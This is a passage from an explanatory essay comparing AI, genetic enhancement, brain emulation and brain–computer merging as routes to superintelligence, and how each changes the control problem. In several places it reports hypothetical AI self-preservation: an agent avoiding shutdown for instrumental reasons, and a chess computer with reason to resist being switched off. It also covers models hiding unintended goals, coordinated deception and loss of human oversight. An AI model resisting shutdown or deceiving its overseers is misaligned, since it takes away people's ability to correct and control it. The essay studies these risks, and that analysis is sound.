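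This would remove much of the basis for instrumental convergence. The agent in the toy case avoids shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from reaching A, B or C later. A service that only has to return a load calculation in the next ten minutes gains nothing from running for years afterwards. Drexler thinks even rapid self-improvement could happen this way, with many specialised tools automating AI research while people decide what to build. For important decisions, people could ask several separately developed systems for plans and have other systems look for faults. Systems with different origins and no shared aims would find it hard to coordinate a deception.

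Customers, however, seem to want agents. Someone who has to pass every result from one service to the next soon becomes the slowest part of the process, and can save a lot of time by delegating the whole job. AISI reports that companies increasingly use AI as agents that carry out long tasks with growing autonomy. Drexler can reply that most of these agents still work on a particular task for a limited time, which makes them closer to his services than to a machine pursuing vast, open-ended goals. This distinction becomes harder to draw as the tasks grow from an afternoon's programming to running a department.

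Drexler's safeguard of independent critics would also cost more than relying on one model. A company with one excellent general model can use it to draft the bridge, calculate the loads and look for faults, so it has little reason to pay for three. The model would then be checking its own work, with the same blind spots and any unintended goals it had picked up in training. Developers could keep the services independent by using separately trained models, but they would have to keep paying for them even when the second-best model was noticeably worse.

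## How the route changes the control problem

Most arguments about losing control concern AI, which developers train, own and can copy. Enhanced people and brain emulations would start from a human mind, so some of those arguments apply to them much less. The table assumes that each route leads to abilities well beyond those of people today, although a single enhanced person might never meet the stricter definitions of superintelligence.

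| | Genetically enhanced person | Person with an AI assistant or implant | Brain emulation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Human, shaped by upbringing | The person's own, plus whatever the AI learned in training | Those of the person scanned, if the scan captures them | Whatever training produces |
| How well others can read its motives | About as well as anyone's, but less well if it is far cleverer | The person's as before, the AI's poorly | Fairly well at first, from knowing the original person | Poorly, though developers can record everything inside it |
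| Copying | Impossible | Only the AI part | Easy | Easy |
| Speed | Ordinary | Fast only in the AI part | Limited by hardware | Fast already |
| Self-modification | Very hard | Easy only in the AI part | Easy to attempt, hard to do safely | Easy to retrain, hard to redesign |
| Legal rights | Full | Full for the person, none for the AI | Unsettled | None |
| Who gains power | Families and states with access | The user and the AI's supplier | Whoever owns the copies | The developer, or the AI if control fails |

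The most important difference between the routes is the values a superintelligence would start with. A child with enhanced intelligence would have ordinary human emotions and spend years learning what other people will tolerate. Many people turn out badly anyway, but human character varies far less than the goals a machine could have, and families and courts have long experience dealing with it.

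Copying increases the damage bad values can do, because it removes the need for willing helpers. If somebody scanned a ruthless general and had the hardware for 10,000 copies, the copies could fill every post where a human officer might have disobeyed. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* calls for a balance of power in which no small set of actors can dominate the rest. That balance is harder to keep when one owner can run a whole workforce of copies.

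Legal rights limit which methods of control people may use. Developers may pause, inspect and retrain an AI because it is property, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny it legal personhood. Nobody may do the same to a citizen for being too intelligent. An emulation would be a difficult case because an owner could restart one that had no rights until it agreed to anything, while giving it full rights might make pausing it count as imprisonment. Full rights would also include voting, so anyone who could afford a million copies of themselves could outvote a city.

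### Enhancing people to solve alignment

In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the two routes and decided to work on AI. He accepted that a kind person already has the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply. But human brains did not evolve to be upgraded, and a small change in brain chemistry can bring on schizophrenia. He thought the risk of insanity would grow as enhancements went further beyond the natural range, whereas engineers could design an AI from the start to improve itself safely. He compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and thought building the aeroplane would be easier. He also expected biological enhancement to take too long, though he was not strongly confident that AI was the easier or safer route.

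In 2025, Yudkowsky instead argued for halting the development of more powerful AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They consider human enhancement the most promising of several things to try during a halt. One important change since 2008 is that developers now train AI without understanding most of what happens inside it, so the advantage of careful design has largely disappeared.

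In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution to alignment from a convincing mistake. Alchemists had the same trouble when they tried to turn lead into gold. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from a few early clues. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond him would notice when they were rationalising, and would no longer expect an idea to work when it won't. They describe humans as "pre-aligned" because the cleverest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else.

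The website's appeal for collaborators, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people can usually follow one another's reasoning and have some chance of telling who is kind. Even if enhanced researchers failed to solve alignment, they might negotiate better treaties or speed up medicine enough that there was less reason to rush towards AI.

*Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that unenhanced researchers, even given a hundred years, would settle on a solution that sounds plausible but doesn't work. That may be too pessimistic about ordinary researchers, and the hopes for enhanced ones may be too high. In 2012 Richard West and colleagues found that people with higher cognitive ability were no better at seeing their own biases, and if anything slightly worse. Someone far more intelligent than Einstein might be different, but the evidence from the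 normal range does not suggest that intelligence prevents overconfidence.

Enhanced people would also arrive slowly, which is a more solid advantage. The first would take nearly two decades to grow up, and everyone else could see how they were turning out. If millions of families used the same methods, the children would grow up with different aims and could keep one another in check. An AI company, by contrast, can run a new model in millions of conversations on its first day, and every copy has the same faults.

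### More capable without being better

Vinge hoped in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence would prove safer than building an artificial mind, but he could not convince himself that it would. He warned that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

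Vinge's hope for machines looks doubtful, though his warning about people still holds. Developers train today's AI on human writing, which includes a great many threats and betrayals, so it is not built from nothing. A lack of aggression also wouldn't be enough to make a machine safe, since Omohundro's chess computer would have a reason to resist being switched off even if it felt no hostility.

In a related argument, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu claimed in 2008 that it is easier to do great harm than equally great good, and that cognitive enhancement would put the means of mass killing within more people's reach. If 1,000 people know how to make a deadly virus, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing it in a given year, the chance of a release that year is about 1%. If enhancement gave 100,000 people this knowledge, the chance would be about 63%.

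In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025), starts from the same asymmetry but reaches the opposite conclusion, that extra intelligence should help good projects more than bad ones, because good outcomes need more ideas. For example, anybody can cut a patient with a knife, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next.

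Which argument is right depends on what people can already do. If those who want to cause a harm already can, such as cutting someone with a knife, more intelligence mainly helps the people trying to prevent it. If the harm is just beyond their ability, as engineering a new virus is for most people, enhancement may enable them to cause it before anyone has a defence. Superintelligent AI may be a danger of both kinds, since companies are already trying to build it and cleverer people could help them succeed.

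Persson and Savulescu concluded that people urgently need moral enhancement too, through education and perhaps biological methods. These biological methods are even less developed than those for raising intelligence. Oxytocin, a hormone often mentioned in this debate, can make people more trusting, but in 2011 experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues it also made Dutch men favour their own group over outsiders. The philosopher John Harris objected that making people unable to do wrong with a treatment would take away their freedom to choose what is right. A moral enhancement programme would also need a test of moral character, and whoever wrote it would have great influence over the next generation.

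Selecting for IQ alone could therefore produce people who are more capable but no wiser. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a 3-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. One reader adds that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none work on preventing an AI catastrophe. So high intelligence doesn't lead people to choose this work, though many may have considered the danger and judged it small.

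Unequal access to enhancement would make Vinge's elite more likely, and the effect depends heavily on how strong the enhancement is. Suppose 1% of children, who would otherwise be average as a group, are enhanced. They will make up about 4% of the people with an IQ above 145 if the enhancement adds 7 IQ points, and about 83% if it adds 50. Benson-Tilsen argues for general access partly because a small group with a new power may escape the rules that everybody else follows.

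### How an emulation's values could change

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* introduces a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) to emulate alignment researchers and run them faster. The discussion's organiser suggests that an uploaded human might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

That guarantee would be strongest on the first day. At 100 times human speed, an emulation would live through about eight years in a month. Few people keep exactly the same priorities for eight years, and the emulation would spend them almost cut off from its old friends, because their replies would seem to take 100 times as long.

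Editing the emulation could also change its values. If the owner makes 100 changes to improve its memory and concentration, and each has a 99% chance of leaving its values alone, the chance that none of them affects its values is only about 37%. The owner might also make several versions and keep whichever works hardest. Over many rounds, this selection could remove the researcher's doubts about the project, even if nobody planned it.

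Vinge thought that a mind that lived forever would have to keep growing, and asked "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" An emulation that cared about its present values would have a reason to resist such change, but it might not notice if the change were gradual.

The owner could save the original scan and ask a fresh copy of the researcher to examine each edited version. The owner could also limit drift by running fast copies for only a week at a time and then restarting them from the saved scan, though they would lose everything they hadn't written down. AI developers have no comparable reference, because nobody has known the character of an earlier version of a model for decades. But the original could check an edited version only while it could still follow that version's thinking, so it would eventually face the same problem as people who supervise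 AI.

### Whether enhancement would also hasten AI

Enhanced people could make AI safer, but they could also build it sooner. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined a "universal accelerator" that sped up everything. It wouldn't change the outcome, because every event would still happen in the same order. Enhancement would therefore change the outcome only if it sped up some kinds of work more than others.

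Suppose that, at present rates, developers would build superintelligence in 40 years and researchers would solve alignment in 50. Enhanced people start work in year 25, when superintelligence is still 15 years away and a solution to alignment is 25 years away.

| Effect of enhanced people | Superintelligence built | Alignment solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 40 | Year 50 |
| Both twice as fast | Year 32.5 | Year 37.5 |
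| AI twice as fast, alignment three times | Year 32.5 | Year 33.3 |
| AI 1.5 times as fast, alignment three times | Year 35 | Year 33.3 |
| AI halted, alignment twice as fast | After the halt | Year 37.5 |

Doubling the speed of both AI and alignment work halves the gap between them, but AI still comes first. Alignment comes first only if its speed-up is more than 25/15, or about 1.67, times as large as AI's.

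Bostrom thought that enhancing human intelligence would probably favour safety. Greater intelligence should help most with problems that people must solve by foresight, and alignment may be such a problem because developers may get only one chance to align a superintelligence. It should help less with improving AI's abilities, which developers can do by trial and error.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects reasons to expect the opposite, though he doesn't believe all of them. AI research offers many experiments, and one new training method can be combined with many designs, so many people can work on it at once. Alignment researchers often make progress by learning why an approach cannot work, and each researcher has to absorb those lessons before adding to them. Alignment may therefore need a few extraordinary thinkers, while AI research can also use many fairly good ones.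 AI companies also offer clever people money and status.

If that is right, a modest gain in intelligence for many people could speed up AI progress more than safety work. A very large gain would be more useful for alignment, but it would also create the sharpest inequality unless it were widely available. The balance may have shifted since 2014. AI now does much of the work at AI companies, and computing power limits their experiments, so extra human intelligence might speed them up less than it once would have.

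Benson-Tilsen also applies a "reversal test". If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best, then making people more intelligent probably would. The best reply is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change in either direction could do harm. This is a stronger argument for raising intelligence slowly than for not raising it.

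Scanning and modelling brains for emulation could teach developers enough to build brain-like AI before anyone had a working emulation, and Bostrom worried that such AI might be especially hard to make safe. Even if emulation came first, somebody would probably build a more capable AI later, so people would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

### Decades against years

An embryo chosen this month could become a researcher in about 2052. One supporter of genetic methods, commenting on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, thought that $200 million to $1 billion might produce strong versions within 5 to 10 years. The first people to benefit from them would start work in the late 2050s at the earliest, which is too late to help with superintelligence if it arrives sooner.

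Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and write that enhancement cannot "run alongside AI development". As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that enhanced researchers are ready before anybody builds superintelligence, and that in this case they would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. Enhancement then reduces the overall risk by 2 percentage points. If a halt to AI development raised the chance that they are ready in time to 80%, they would reduce the overall risk by 8 points. This is why most of the value of a slow route depends on slowing AI down.

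Support for slowing down has grown, but not for a slowdown of close to 25 years. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* reports on an essay that Pachocki published in September 2026. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become more common until there are shared safety standards. Companies might agree on those standards within a few years, which would give researchers more time, but not enough for a child to grow up.

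A halt would also become harder to enforce as it went on. Governments can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use, but they can't find a person working out a better algorithm on an ordinary computer. If such work reduced the computation needed for a given system by a factor of only 1.3 a year, far below the recent rate, the system would need about 1/700 as much after 25 years. The halt is meant to last until there are enhanced people, but they would be unusually good at this work, so it would have to restrain them too.

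AI progress could also stall without a halt, if present methods stopped improving or money ran out. Enhancement would then be useful insurance, and someone who thinks a long delay is fairly likely has good reason to fund it now. Methods that worked on adults would avoid much of the wait, but the proposals for editing adult brains are highly uncertain. AI assistants are the only form of amplification sure to arrive as soon as AI does.

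### Keeping up by merging

Elon Musk has long presented Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with AI. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, the entrepreneur Trent McConaghy describes developing brain–computer interfaces faster as an answer to artificial superintelligence. The hope is that if a machine becomes part of a person, its abilities will belong to that person too.

Because people can express only about ten bits a second, the person's share of the thinking would shrink as the machine improved. If the person and the machine did equal amounts today and the machine's part grew tenfold a year, the person would be doing about 0.1% of the total after three years.

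A person who does only a small share of the thinking can still be in control. A woman might tell an AI to invest her savings so that she can retire at 60, and to avoid arms companies. The AI does nearly all the thinking, but she can check the balance and the list of investments, and move her money if she is unhappy. She has much less control if she asks the AI what she ought to want from retirement and can't follow the reasons for its answer. She would have even less if an implant made the advice feel like her own idea.

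Choosing from a list that an AI has made gives a person less control than it appears to. If the AI narrows ten million possible plans to ten, it has made about 19.9 bits of selection in Ashby's sense, and the person who picks one of the ten adds about 3.3 bits. That person can freely choose any of the ten, but can't choose a plan the AI left out.

Competition would push people to make even fewer decisions themselves. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* discusses how people could lose influence without any machine seizing power, because machines became the more competitive option for work, decisions and even companionship. A firm that has its staff approve every step may lose customers to a firm that skips approval. People who merged with machines could keep the right to overrule them but find that using it almost always put them at a disadvantage, as in today's human–computer chess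 teams.

A direct link to the brain could help in some cases. In 2017, Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had volunteers wear electrode caps while watching a robot sort objects. When the system detected the brain's response to a mistake, the robot could correct itself without waiting for anyone to speak or press a button. This could make supervision faster, but the person still has to recognise the mistake.

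Merging also leaves the alignment problem unsolved. The machine's goals would still come from its training, and its supplier could change them with an overnight update. A person who relied on it for 99.9% of their thinking would find the machine very hard to switch off.

### If limits rise with human ability

OpenAI's proposed limits on AI would loosen as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman want AI to maximise human empowerment, and they cite this goal as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. According to Constantin, they leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

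The effect of human enhancement on a limit tied to human ability would depend on which people count. If AI could be at most twice as good as the best human expert, one enhanced mathematician could raise the limit for every company, while everybody else would be no better at checking the AI's proofs. A limit based on the average adult would hardly move for decades. If people could use AI tools when they were tested, every improvement in AI would also raise the human score, and the limit might never constrain AI. A company that sold both AI and brain implants would have a commercial reason to exaggerate the implants' benefits. Perplexity can't resolve these problems because it has no human baseline.

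It would be safer to loosen a limit on an AI's capability only when people become better at supervising it. To measure this, an inspector could hide 100 serious faults in an AI's work and count how many a team found using tools the inspector specified. If enhancement or better tools raised the count from 60 to 90, that would be some reason to allow a more capable system. A rise in the team's IQ scores would not be a reason if the team still found only 60 faults.
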